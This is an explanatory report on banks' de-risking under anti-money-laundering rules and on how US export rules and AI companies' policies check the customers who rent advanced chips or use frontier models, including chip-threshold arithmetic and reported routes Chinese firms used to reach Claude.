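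The researchers argue that the firms did not export less just because correspondents had dropped banks in economies that were already failing. The two groups of firms had followed similar paths before the losses, although one of the two statistical methods found small differences. Across 17 countries, export growth was also 8 percentage points lower where many correspondents had left than where few or none had, so rival firms at home did not simply pick up the lost orders.

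The estimates describe what happens to a firm once its bank loses a correspondent. They do not show that fear of fines caused each loss, so the researchers rely on their survey for evidence of the cause. Of 91 respondent banks, 37 percent said the main reason was that the relationship brought in too little business to justify the extra checks. Another 32 percent blamed stricter enforcement of money-laundering law, and only 3 percent blamed weaker demand from their customers.

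### Payments to listed countries

Collin and colleagues could date the trigger more precisely, because FATF publishes the date on which it lists a country. In monthly counts of customer payments from 2004 to mid-2014, payments to listed countries fell, but only after a year or more. The fall was about as large when FATF merely published its concerns as when it urged governments to consider the risks. Banks seem to have reacted more to the listing itself than to the instructions that came with it.

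The fall was no greater in payments from the United States or other FATF members, where enforcement was strictest, which counts against the view that American fines caused it. The study also found no statistically significant fall in remittances, and aid to listed countries, if anything, rose. But its data stop around the time of the BNP Paribas fine, so it provides little evidence about the years in which banks cut ties with correspondent banks fastest.

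### Somalia

Somalia had almost no working banks after its government collapsed in 1991, and money-transfer firms took their place. Migrants pay cash to an agent in London or Minneapolis, and the firm pays out in Somalia. The firm needs an ordinary bank account in the migrants' country to gather the money and send it on. Rice and colleagues cite an estimate that remittances are worth more than a quarter of Somalia's GDP.

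In 2013 the British bank Barclays told many money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, the largest Somali one, that it would close their accounts. Dahabshiil won a court order delaying the closure that November and settled with the bank the following April. In February 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled much of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, closed its Somali firms' accounts, and the Australian bank Westpac did the same within weeks. Oxfam and two other groups warned in *Hanging by a Thread* (2015) that families could lose the money they used for food and school fees.

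The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, interviewed 12 money-transfer companies serving Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal for a 2018 report. All 12 had lost bank accounts or faced restrictions on them in the previous ten years, and nine had turned to channels outside the banks, such as cash couriers. Australia's financial intelligence agency recorded a decline in remittances to Somalia in 2014 and 2015 and blamed de-risking, according to Collin and colleagues. A fall in recorded transfers doesn't necessarily mean that families received less, because cash carried by couriers may not be recorded.

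The closures and the switch to cash certainly happened, but their effect on what Somali families spent is uncertain because no study of those families is as well designed as the one of Balkan exporters.

### The case that the damage was exaggerated

Nance, Tsingou and Kay accept in *Heat versus Light* (Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 2021) that de-risking was happening. They find much less support for the claim that it did great damage, and they doubt that anti-money-laundering rules caused it.

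Cross-border payments grew even as correspondent banks disappeared. Between 2011 and 2019, the number of payment messages rose by about 45 percent and their total value by about 22 percent. Small island states and dependent territories lost the most correspondents, but the value of their payments still rose by about 25 percent. In Vanuatu, which lost 58 percent of its correspondents, the value of payments rose by 65 percent.

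Remittance prices did not surge as predicted either. Sending $200 cost about 9.5 percent of the amount in 2009 and 7.2 percent at the end of 2017. Smets puts the cost at 6.5 percent in early 2025. In Latin America and the Caribbean, it rose slightly from 5.9 percent in 2018 to 6.2 percent in 2019, but was still below the world average.

Nance and colleagues argue that the decline began too early for the large fines to have caused it. It was under way by 2011, before those fines, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) traces it to the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Regulators then made banks hold more capital and cash, which made a low-profit business harder to justify. The public debate came later. Of 2,170 news items that mentioned both de-risking and laundering, 96 percent date from 2014 or after.

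They also think the fines were less of a threat than banks claim. According to the IMF, breaches of money-laundering rules made up only 16 percent of banks' total misconduct costs. The largest cases involved years of deliberate or reckless conduct, often in breach of sanctions, so a careful bank had little reason to fear similar fines. HSBC's $1.9 billion penalty was 0.07 percent of its assets, and its profit rose the next year.

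Their best evidence is the World Bank's 2015 survey, which asked why correspondent banks were closing accounts. Of the large international banks, 95 percent named concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing, compared with 48 percent of the banking authorities and 19 percent of the local banks that had lost accounts. The authorities mentioned lack of profit most often. The large banks had a reason to blame the rules because they wanted lighter ones, and a complaint on behalf of poor countries was more persuasive than one about their own costs.

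The evidence from charities is similar. Two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks in 2016, though only 15 percent had it regularly. Yet Europe was the region where they most often met delays in sending money, and the Middle East and North Africa made up only a tenth of the places they named. If fear of terrorist financing were the whole explanation, the order should be roughly reversed.

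Nance and colleagues acknowledge that some places were hit hard, but they call these cases exceptional and conclude that governments should deal with them directly instead of rewriting money-laundering rules around them.

### Where both sides can be right

Much of the dispute is over how far totals hide exceptions. A few large countries dominate world payments, so world totals are a poor guide to small places. Of 228 countries and territories, 78 saw the value of their payments fall between 2011 and 2019. In CPMI's figures to 2022, Anguilla lost 78 percent of its correspondents while its payments grew by 77 percent in value. Belize lost 54 percent, and its payments fell by 30 percent. Borchert and colleagues measured individual firms, which matters because a country's total payments can rise while thousands of its small exporters lose their foreign customers.

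Those totals may also exaggerate the growth. A payment that passes through more banks produces more SWIFT messages, even if the customer sends the same amount. Rice and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the growth came from longer payment chains.

The disagreement over causes is partly about wording. In the model, a bank leaves when revenue is below the cost of checking plus the expected penalty. One banker might call such an account unprofitable and another might say compliance has become too expensive, but both are describing the same calculation. The most common answer in the survey by Borchert and colleagues combined the two reasons. The World Bank's survey offered profit and money laundering as separate reasons, and this difference probably explains some of the gap between the two surveys.

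The decline began too early for the fines to have started it, but they may have made it worse. In 2012 Africa lost 0.5 percent of its correspondents and western Europe 1.4 percent. By 2017 both were losing more than 5 percent a year. The modest size of HSBC's fine doesn't settle how much banks feared the next one. Thomas Curry, who supervised America's national banks at the time, told Nance in an interview that the prospect of criminal prosecution was a major motivation. The distinction between sanctions and money-laundering rules matters for reforming the law, but it matters much less to a bank deciding whether a foreign customer is worth the trouble, because the bank needs to know who the customer is either way.

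Some of the lost business was also the kind that the rules were meant to stop. The value of payments fell most in Cyprus (82 percent) and Latvia (78 percent), which had both been centers for money from the former Soviet Union. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Lee, Fracassi and Roukny compared countries before and after FATF evaluated them. Stronger rules cut trade between pairs of countries by 4 percent and raised foreign direct investment by 8 percent. The trade fell mainly in goods that launderers often use for false invoices, so some of it may have existed only on those invoices.

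*Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs 2025), a Federal Reserve study, comes closest to reconciling the two sides. It uses prices that World Bank researchers collected between 2012 and 2023 by posing as customers who wanted to send $200 or $500 abroad, mostly from rich countries to poorer ones. Where enforcement was weak, companies charged similar prices whatever the risk, so safe routes subsidized dangerous ones. Strong enforcement tied prices to risk, which made transfers cheaper for most countries and more expensive for the riskiest.

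Stebunovs also finds that prices fell for countries that entered FATF's monitoring with a credible promise to reform, and rose for those that made no commitment. Companies seem to have used a government's cooperation to predict its future conduct. Higher prices are less severe than a mass exit, but customers pay them because their government refused to cooperate, a decision they did not make.

The evidence suggests that customer checks and fear of penalties were one of several causes of banks' retreat, and probably a large one after 2014. Very few places lost all access, but small exporters, money-transfer firms and some small island states suffered serious harm that world averages do not show.

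### Where the money went

The remaining payments go through fewer and more distant banks. Rice and colleagues found that the percentage drop in a country's direct links to other countries was about half the percentage drop in its correspondents. A payment from a Pacific island may now pass through two other banks before it reaches New York, and each repeats the checks and charges for them. Smets suspects that the remaining banks also use their stronger position to charge more than the work costs.

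Other payments left the banks entirely. Most countries received more in remittances in 2018 than in 2012 despite having fewer correspondent banks. Rice and colleagues warn that some of this money may have moved through informal cash networks and unregulated cryptocurrency platforms, though skeptics find the increase reassuring. Foreigners hold nearly 80 percent of all $100 bills, and more of them go to countries with a reputation for corruption. One estimate put illegal activity involving Bitcoin at $76 billion a year before Huione's marketplace grew. Both channels existed before de-risking and have other uses, so these figures do not show how much of their traffic de-risking caused.

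It is hard to tell whether bank due diligence cut whole regions off, because money that leaves the banks also leaves the records officials check. The GAO concluded that the US Treasury could not tell how far money-transfer firms' loss of bank accounts had changed remittances, since its data did not separate money sent through banks from money sent by other means. When a New York bank closes a Somali money-transfer firm's account, it stops seeing the firm's payments and can no longer report suspicious ones. If the money is then carried as cash, no one else can report it either.

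### The official response, 2023 to 2025

Congress ordered the US Treasury to study de-risking, and the Treasury published its strategy in April 2023. It named lack of profit as the main reason that banks dropped customers, and listed compliance costs among the things that reduce profit. It said the most affected groups were small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks with little correspondent business. The Treasury recommended more consistent bank examinations, better training for examiners and a review of how much notice banks give before closing an account, mostly as proposals for further work.

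In the model, such changes would lower a bank's estimate of p, the chance of the fine. The $2 million market becomes profitable only if that chance falls from 1 percent to below 0.5 percent, so a reassuring speech by a regulator will not be enough unless banks believe the chance has fallen that far. Reassurance would not make a market profitable if it is worth less than the cost of the checks.

FATF changed its standards in February 2025. Recommendation 1 now requires countries to take measures "proportionate" to the risk instead of "commensurate" with it. Countries must also allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low, and supervisors should guard against banks doing more than the risk requires. FATF no longer treats customers a bank never meets in person as a likely sign of high risk if the bank has suitable safeguards. In June it issued new guidance on serving poor customers.

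This should make it easier for a local bank to open an account for a farmer with few documents. It does less for that bank's own account in New York, for which FATF still bans simplified checks. The new wording will also matter only if national examiners follow it. They have reason to be cautious, because they may have to explain to a legislature why they let a bad account pass, but nobody asks them about the accounts that a bank closed.

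President Trump's August 2025 order on "fair banking" told American regulators to stop using a customer's reputation as a reason for concern and to look for banks that had closed accounts over politics or religion. It mainly concerned customers in the United States, and a bank could still drop a foreign respondent bank because the checks cost too much.

Other measures lower a correspondent's costs or raise its revenue. In 2018 the African Export-Import Bank opened Mansa, a shared database of African banks and companies, so that correspondents would not each have to collect the same documents. This lowers F if correspondents trust the files. In the eastern Caribbean, local banks jointly bought the businesses of departing foreign banks, which gives them more revenue to offer a correspondent.

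Some governments now pay to keep a bank in place. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, was about to lose its only bank, Australia's Bendigo Bank, which had decided to leave. In December 2024 Australia signed a treaty with Nauru, and Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest, agreed to take over. In return Nauru gave Australia a say over its dealings with other countries in security, banking and telecommunications. Bank of China had explored entering Nauru earlier that year.

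## How are customers checked before they can rent advanced chips?

Unlike banks, American companies that rent out computing power had no general legal duty to identify their customers for most of the history of cloud computing, and a foreign customer could often open an account with an email address and a payment card. On November 19, 2026, a rule took effect that requires data centers outside the United States to find out whether a customer renting large numbers of American AI chips is Chinese, Russian or from another arms-embargoed country. American officials had been trying since early 2021 to require customer checks for rented computing power.

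### From hackers to AI models

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed the first order on the subject, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreigners who open accounts. Foreign hackers had been renting servers from these companies, often through resellers abroad, to make their attacks seem to come from inside the United States, and dropping each server before investigators could trace it. The order also provided for "special measures" against foreign countries and customers, the same term used for the Treasury's powers over foreign banks under section 311.

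In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for AI computing power. A cloud company would check only customers who rent enough compute to train a model near the frontier, and the government would move the threshold as chips improved. Nearly all cloud customers would be exempt, whereas banks must check everyone who opens an account. In late October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to report foreigners who used their machines to train large AI models.

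On January 29, 2024, Commerce proposed a rule under both orders that would have required American cloud companies to collect each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. The companies would also have had to make their foreign resellers collect the same information, and stop dealing with those that refused. The reseller requirement addressed nested access, in which a hacker who bought from a reseller in another country was invisible to the American company.

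The special measures would have let the Commerce Secretary prohibit or restrict cloud accounts from a whole country. The 2021 order required the Secretary to first weigh factors including evidence that hackers had obtained American cloud services in the country, how much malicious activity came from there, whether it had a legal-assistance treaty with the United States, and how successful American officials had been in getting information from it. The last of these is close to a measure of how a government responds when another country sends it a name and an address. The Secretary would also have had to consider the harm to legitimate business in the country.

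Comments closed in April 2024, and Commerce published no final version before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. His own 2021 order still provides a legal basis for the identity checks and special measures, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

Biden's officials had meanwhile written a much broader rule on chips, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarizes the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, and arms-embargoed countries could buy practically none. Each remaining country had a cap of about 50,000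 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and a company could get its own allowance by meeting published security standards.

The middle tier included countries that considered themselves close allies, such as Poland and Switzerland. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule, but Commerce announced on May 13 that it would not enforce it.

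### Why renting escaped the export rules

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the customer received neither the hardware nor any controlled software, so nothing had crossed a border. This reasoning made sense when a typical customer was running payroll on a rented server, but much less once the chips themselves were scarce.

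Chinese companies leased capacity in Southeast Asia, especially in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. Some of this leasing was lawful under the 2009 advice. Investigators suspect that other chips went to China illegally, including through Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company.

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses "SI" where earlier rules used "AI", but the chips are the same. A recent executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, requires the change. BIS states in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent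 had complained the week before that Commerce was late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China.

BIS put conditions on advanced chips instead of declaring that renting them out is an export. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, or moves it from one foreign country to another, now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides a lot of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. American export law also treats a change in a chip's use within one foreign country as a "transfer". A data center in Johor therefore makes a transfer if it bought its chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, even though the chips don't move. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original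 sale.

### The license test

A data center needs a license once a customer's compute use passes a threshold, if the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries. Hong Kong counts as part of China, which is on the list. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

A search for a parent company can miss the beneficial owner, who is always a person. A Singapore company whose only shareholder is a Chinese citizen living in Singapore has no Chinese parent company. Companies can also move their headquarters, as Manus, an AI company founded in China, did in 2025 when it relocated to Singapore. BIS partly addresses these gaps by telling data centers and chip exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. This would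 include a Chinese investor with 30 percent of the shares, though that stake alone apparently does not require a license.

The rule applies only to someone with "knowledge" of the customer. Export law defines knowledge broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. A data center therefore can't protect itself by leaving the ownership question off its application form. But the definition does little against a front company with genuine papers, because a seller who asked, received a real registry extract and saw nothing odd doesn't have knowledge. The outcome depends on what should have looked odd to the seller. In May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to check whether a customer was founded after the October 2022 controls and who its parent company is.

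A data center that was already serving such customers has 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. A 1995 executive order gives the government up to 90 days to decide an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer until the deadline. The penalty for missing it is "future export restrictions", so the operator may be unable to buy more chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal "significant but contestable", and operators that relied on the 2009 advice have good reason to contest them.

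BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption covers a large and ordinary use of rented chips, but it is hard to enforce because the same chips can train a language model, and the operator usually has to take the customer's word about how they are used. Operators can see how heavily a customer is using the chips, and the two uses tend to differ in this respect, but a customer who mixes them would be difficult to catch.

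### How many chips is 12,000,000?

BIS measures computing power in "total processing performance" (TPP). To get a chip's TPP, multiply the number of calculations it can do per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 989 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 = 15,824

The rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, so the number of H100s is

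12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A customer can use 758 of them without triggering the requirement, and the 759th takes it over. Newer chips reach the limit sooner.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 20,900 | 575 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 40,000 | 301 |

Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks of 72. Four racks of B200-class chips total about 11.5 million TPP, and a fifth would push the total over the threshold.

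Few customers are near this threshold. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 758 H100s around the clock costs about $13 million a year. A university laboratory or start-up renting a few dozen chips can be from any country without causing the data center to need a license. This is the main advantage of a quantity threshold over banks' customer checks, which cost nearly as much for a small customer as for a large one.

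The threshold is still low enough to affect serious AI work, though it would slow a company as skilled as DeepSeek more than stop it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same TPP but slower links between chips. That cluster had a TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit. With 758 chips used as efficiently, the same run would have taken about five months instead of two, and the company would have had no chips to spare for the experiments that precede such a run.

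A customer could also split its rentals, much as people split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. BIS adds together "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer over three connected buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single unit. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators. It would have 3,500 chips, with 4.6 times the permitted TPP, yet no operator would exceed the threshold or be able to see the company's other rentals. The company would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it could easily run finished models or test many small ones.

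It is also unclear whether operators should count chips separately for each customer or across customers. BIS writes of access for "an entity", which suggests separate counts. Morrison Foerster writes of compute provided to "companies", which could mean a combined count, and advises operators to consider keeping customers from listed countries on separate equipment. If the count is combined, ten Chinese start-ups with 80 chips each would put a data center over the limit. A cautious operator would then refuse Chinese customers of any size, which is how de-risking starts. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on this before the consultation closes on January 19, 2027.

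### Checking the customer's customer

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data center in Johor rents 1,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, to a software firm in Kuala Lumpur. The firm and its parent company are both Malaysian, but the firm rents 900 of the chips to a game studio in Jakarta owned by a company in Shenzhen. The studio has access to about 14.2 million TPP, so the arrangement needs a license.

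A correspondent bank in the same position would not have to check the studio. The November rule covers "direct or indirect access", and ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies from the listed countries must identify their end users. This stricter duty is practical because few renters use hundreds of chips. The data center in Johor might have a dozen such renters, while a large respondent bank has millions of depositors.

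The operator still has to find out that the studio exists. It has a contract with the software firm and sees network traffic from Indonesia. It can ask the firm who is using the chips, write the question into the contract, and look up the studio in the Indonesian company registry. If a nominee in Jakarta holds the studio's shares for the Shenzhen company, the operator needs a suspicious detail or outside help to discover this. The chip manufacturer is further removed and depends on what the operator reports when ordering.

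### Licenses for five countries

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Chips for a company are exempt if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a license to equip a data center in Johor, but Google doesn't. The requirement covers American-designed chips, including those made abroad, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

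The case for the exception is that American courts can fine an American company and order it to produce records, which they cannot easily do to a Malaysian one. The data-center test still applies to American companies, so Google would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Johor to a Chinese firm. But the exception gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over local competitors whose conduct may be just as good.

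BIS says Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider consequences, including import restrictions, a lower status for those countries in American export rules, and blacklisting or temporary export bans for the foreigners involved. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The phrase "tolerate evasion" comes close to describing a sheltering state, but BIS's summary does not define it.

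Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore in 2025, but only 1 percent of its chips were in use there, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the chips never entered the country, because companies there place orders for delivery elsewhere. An invoice address is therefore not good evidence of where a chip is. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but would help American officials check how companies there use their chips and would act against firms that used Singapore to get around the rules.

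In a statement on the day of the announcement, Singapore's government called the country "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its home affairs ministry also complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, and singled out a case involving Super Micro, an American server maker (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If failing to answer requests is a sign that a government tolerates evasion, that standard should apply to the United States as well as Singapore.

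Malaysia has more to lose, because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment its government approved in the first nine months of 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* reported (Mustaffa, 2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects depending on Chinese customers might struggle to find funding. An unnamed former project manager in Shanghai guessed that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Data centers that mostly serve online shopping or social media are less exposed.

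The Malaysian government told data centre operators to comply with US AI chip rules and, after Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms, not to host or serve those firms. But the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports, adding, "We cannot simply accuse" (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). On December 1 he told parliament that customs officials had no complete record of who was importing the chips, and that he had asked Washington for a list (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

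Malaysia's request for the names is more than an excuse, because Nvidia and the American authorities hold sales records that Malaysia lacks. Malaysia has required a permit to ship American AI chips out of the country since July 2025, but that would not show who brought them in. Washington can now easily test whether Malaysia is weak or complicit by handing over the names and seeing whether Malaysian officials visit the buildings. If Washington refused to share the names, it would find it hard to sustain a later accusation that Malaysia "tolerates evasion".

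On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, but not one that stopped Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about manufacturing, which the data-center test does not cover, but a government that wants Chinese factories and American chips will be reluctant to investigate Chinese companies harder than it must.

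Brazil's inclusion on the list was a surprise. BIS never explains it, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026), which suspects the reason is a data center under construction at the port of Pecém for TikTok, whose founding company, ByteDance, is Chinese. Much of TikTok's computing goes into recommending videos, which the rule exempts from the data-center test, but chips going to Brazil still need a separate license. The country rule could also affect the Brazilian federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026).

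Industry complaints so far are mostly about uncertainty. *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reported that companies in Malaysia want clearer guidance on the licenses, and Johari expects firms with non-American customers to face longer checks. A long enough delay can have the same effect as a refusal, because a data center pays interest on its building while it waits for chips. Its bank therefore has to consider whether the license will be granted.

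### The list of five beside FATF's lists

A country normally gets a year to improve before FATF puts it on the grey list. It can read the criteria FATF used, a report explaining its ratings, and the action plan it must complete to be removed.

BIS's summary and opening explanation of the November rule give no figures or cases for any of the five countries and set no steps that would end the license requirement. They also use different standards. The summary puts the countries on the list for "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the explanation for "an unacceptable risk", though a risk can be higher than normal and still be acceptable. BIS released the rule on a Monday and it took effect that Thursday, so the five governments had three days' public notice rather than a year's.

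The American approach has advantages over FATF's. FATF's members decide by consensus, which has protected Russia and Pakistan, and its criteria can go out of date, as they did when Cambodia left the grey list while its scam compounds were still running. Smugglers can change routes in weeks, and publishing exact criteria would also show them which countries were about to come under suspicion. Some of the evidence is presumably secret.

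The rules could still give countries a defined way out. When FATF's lists lead countries to change their laws, it is because a minister can tell parliament what to pass and what the country will get in return. Singapore and Malaysia have no comparable list of steps to agree to, so they can only bargain. Singapore has begun to do so, and on November 17 its digital minister and the head of BIS agreed to work on practical arrangements for what Singapore calls "trusted access". Rich countries with good connections in Washington tend to do well in such talks, and Indonesia and Brazil may do worse even if their records are no worse.

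The 2021 order would have been a better model in this respect. Its list of factors for special measures is short and vague, but it includes harm to legitimate business, and foreign governments could learn from it that answering American requests for information counts in their favor. Under the abandoned 2025 tiers, governments could also see how to raise their allowance.

### Chips sold to China, and the bills in Congress

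In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of H200-class chips to China from near-automatic refusal to case-by-case review. Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer must show that it screens its own customers, so that it does not give remote access to people whom American rules bar from using the chips.

This condition requires a good deal of trust, because a Chinese cloud company vets Chinese customers using Chinese registries, and American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect the premises. A bank would call this a respondent relationship in a country rated high-risk, and would want at least audits and site visits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the H200 policy creates ambiguity and enforcement problems, besides giving China more high-end chips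 than it would otherwise have. The policy also makes the November rule less drastic than it first looks, because a Chinese company can now apply for a license to own an H200 in Shanghai as well as to rent hundreds of them in Johor.

Congress may go further. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on January 12, 2026, would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The Senate has its own version, S. 3519. Wise (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026) expects that cloud companies would have to do enhanced due diligence and keep records of individual transactions if the act became law. Other Senate bills would have Commerce track chips after sale, or let Congress review licenses for selling them to China.

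The act would still matter after the November rule, because BIS based that rule on the movement of chips abroad. A chip that stays in Virginia is never exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so a Chinese company that rents 2,000 chips there seems to fall outside the new test. Other American rules do forbid helping foreign militaries and weapons programs. The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to identify the Chinese customer.

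## How are customers checked before they can use the strongest models?

American law does not generally require AI companies to identify the people who use their models. However, sanctions law forbids them to serve some customers, and the government can intervene directly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from two Claude models, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Otherwise, companies write their own rules and publish them in terms of service and help pages. Anthropic and OpenAI both start with the customer's country and ask for more evidence before giving access to more dangerous capabilities.

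### The customer's country

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it sells API access, and Anthropic publishes one for Claude, *Where can I access Claude?* Neither list includes China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba or Venezuela. OpenAI's list has 13 countries that Anthropic's does not: Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen.

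Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of supported countries are a poor guide to which governments shelter misuse. Cambodia is on both, and OpenAI's includes Myanmar, which FATF has blacklisted. The lists also have no stated criteria or anything like FATF's action plans, so an Ethiopian minister who wanted Claude for the country's universities would not know what to change.

OpenAI may block or suspend accounts that use its API, or offer it to others, outside the listed countries. But customers can fake their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. Some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude this way, according to RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Mali is not on Anthropic's list either, yet the consultant who built a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build it. Either he got around the restriction or Mali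 came off the list later.

### The customer's owners

In September 2025 Anthropic began restricting customers by ownership as well as location. It stopped selling to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company, RTÉ reported. The rule also covers customers who buy Claude through a cloud company, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

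According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data and work with intelligence agencies, and that such companies could use Claude to speed up their own AI development, for example by distillation. Banks seldom judge customers by what a government could force them to do. A respondent bank in a badly supervised country can show a correspondent bank that its own controls are good, but a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company cannot prove that Beijing will never give its parent an order. China's foreign ministry said it was unfamiliar with the case and opposed the "weaponisation" of trade and technology.

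The 50 percent threshold is high compared with the 25 percent that banks use for ordinary companies. A joint venture passes if a Shenzhen company owns exactly half of it. On a literal reading, a Singapore firm wholly owned by a Chinese citizen also passes, and the parent-company test for chips has the same gap.

Indirect ownership is harder to calculate. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60 percent of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Kuala Lumpur. Multiplying the stakes gives

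0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

so the Shenzhen company owns 36 percent of the software firm, and the firm passes. The US Treasury, which uses a similar threshold for sanctions, would instead treat the majority-owned holding company as if it were the parent, and the firm would fail with 60 percent. Only the Treasury's method is hard to evade, since under the other a parent could shrink its stake on paper by adding another holding company.

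Anthropic's revised policy on access to Claude took effect on November 12, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*, it excludes overseas companies controlled from unsupported areas. That might exclude a company run from Beijing by someone who owns few of its shares.

Anthropic has had difficulty enforcing its restrictions on Chinese firms. Chang's (2026) *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* relayed reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* named Microsoft's Azure as one of the routes. Anthropic said it was expanding its detection systems and closing the accounts it found.

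An Anthropic executive had put the cost of the 2025 rule in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The company has since disclosed in its share prospectus that 5 to 7 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account bans. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion, far more than the executive's estimate. The figure covers every kind of breach, so the share from China is unknown. It does mean that many customers passed whatever checks they faced at the start and broke the rules for a while before Anthropic caught them.

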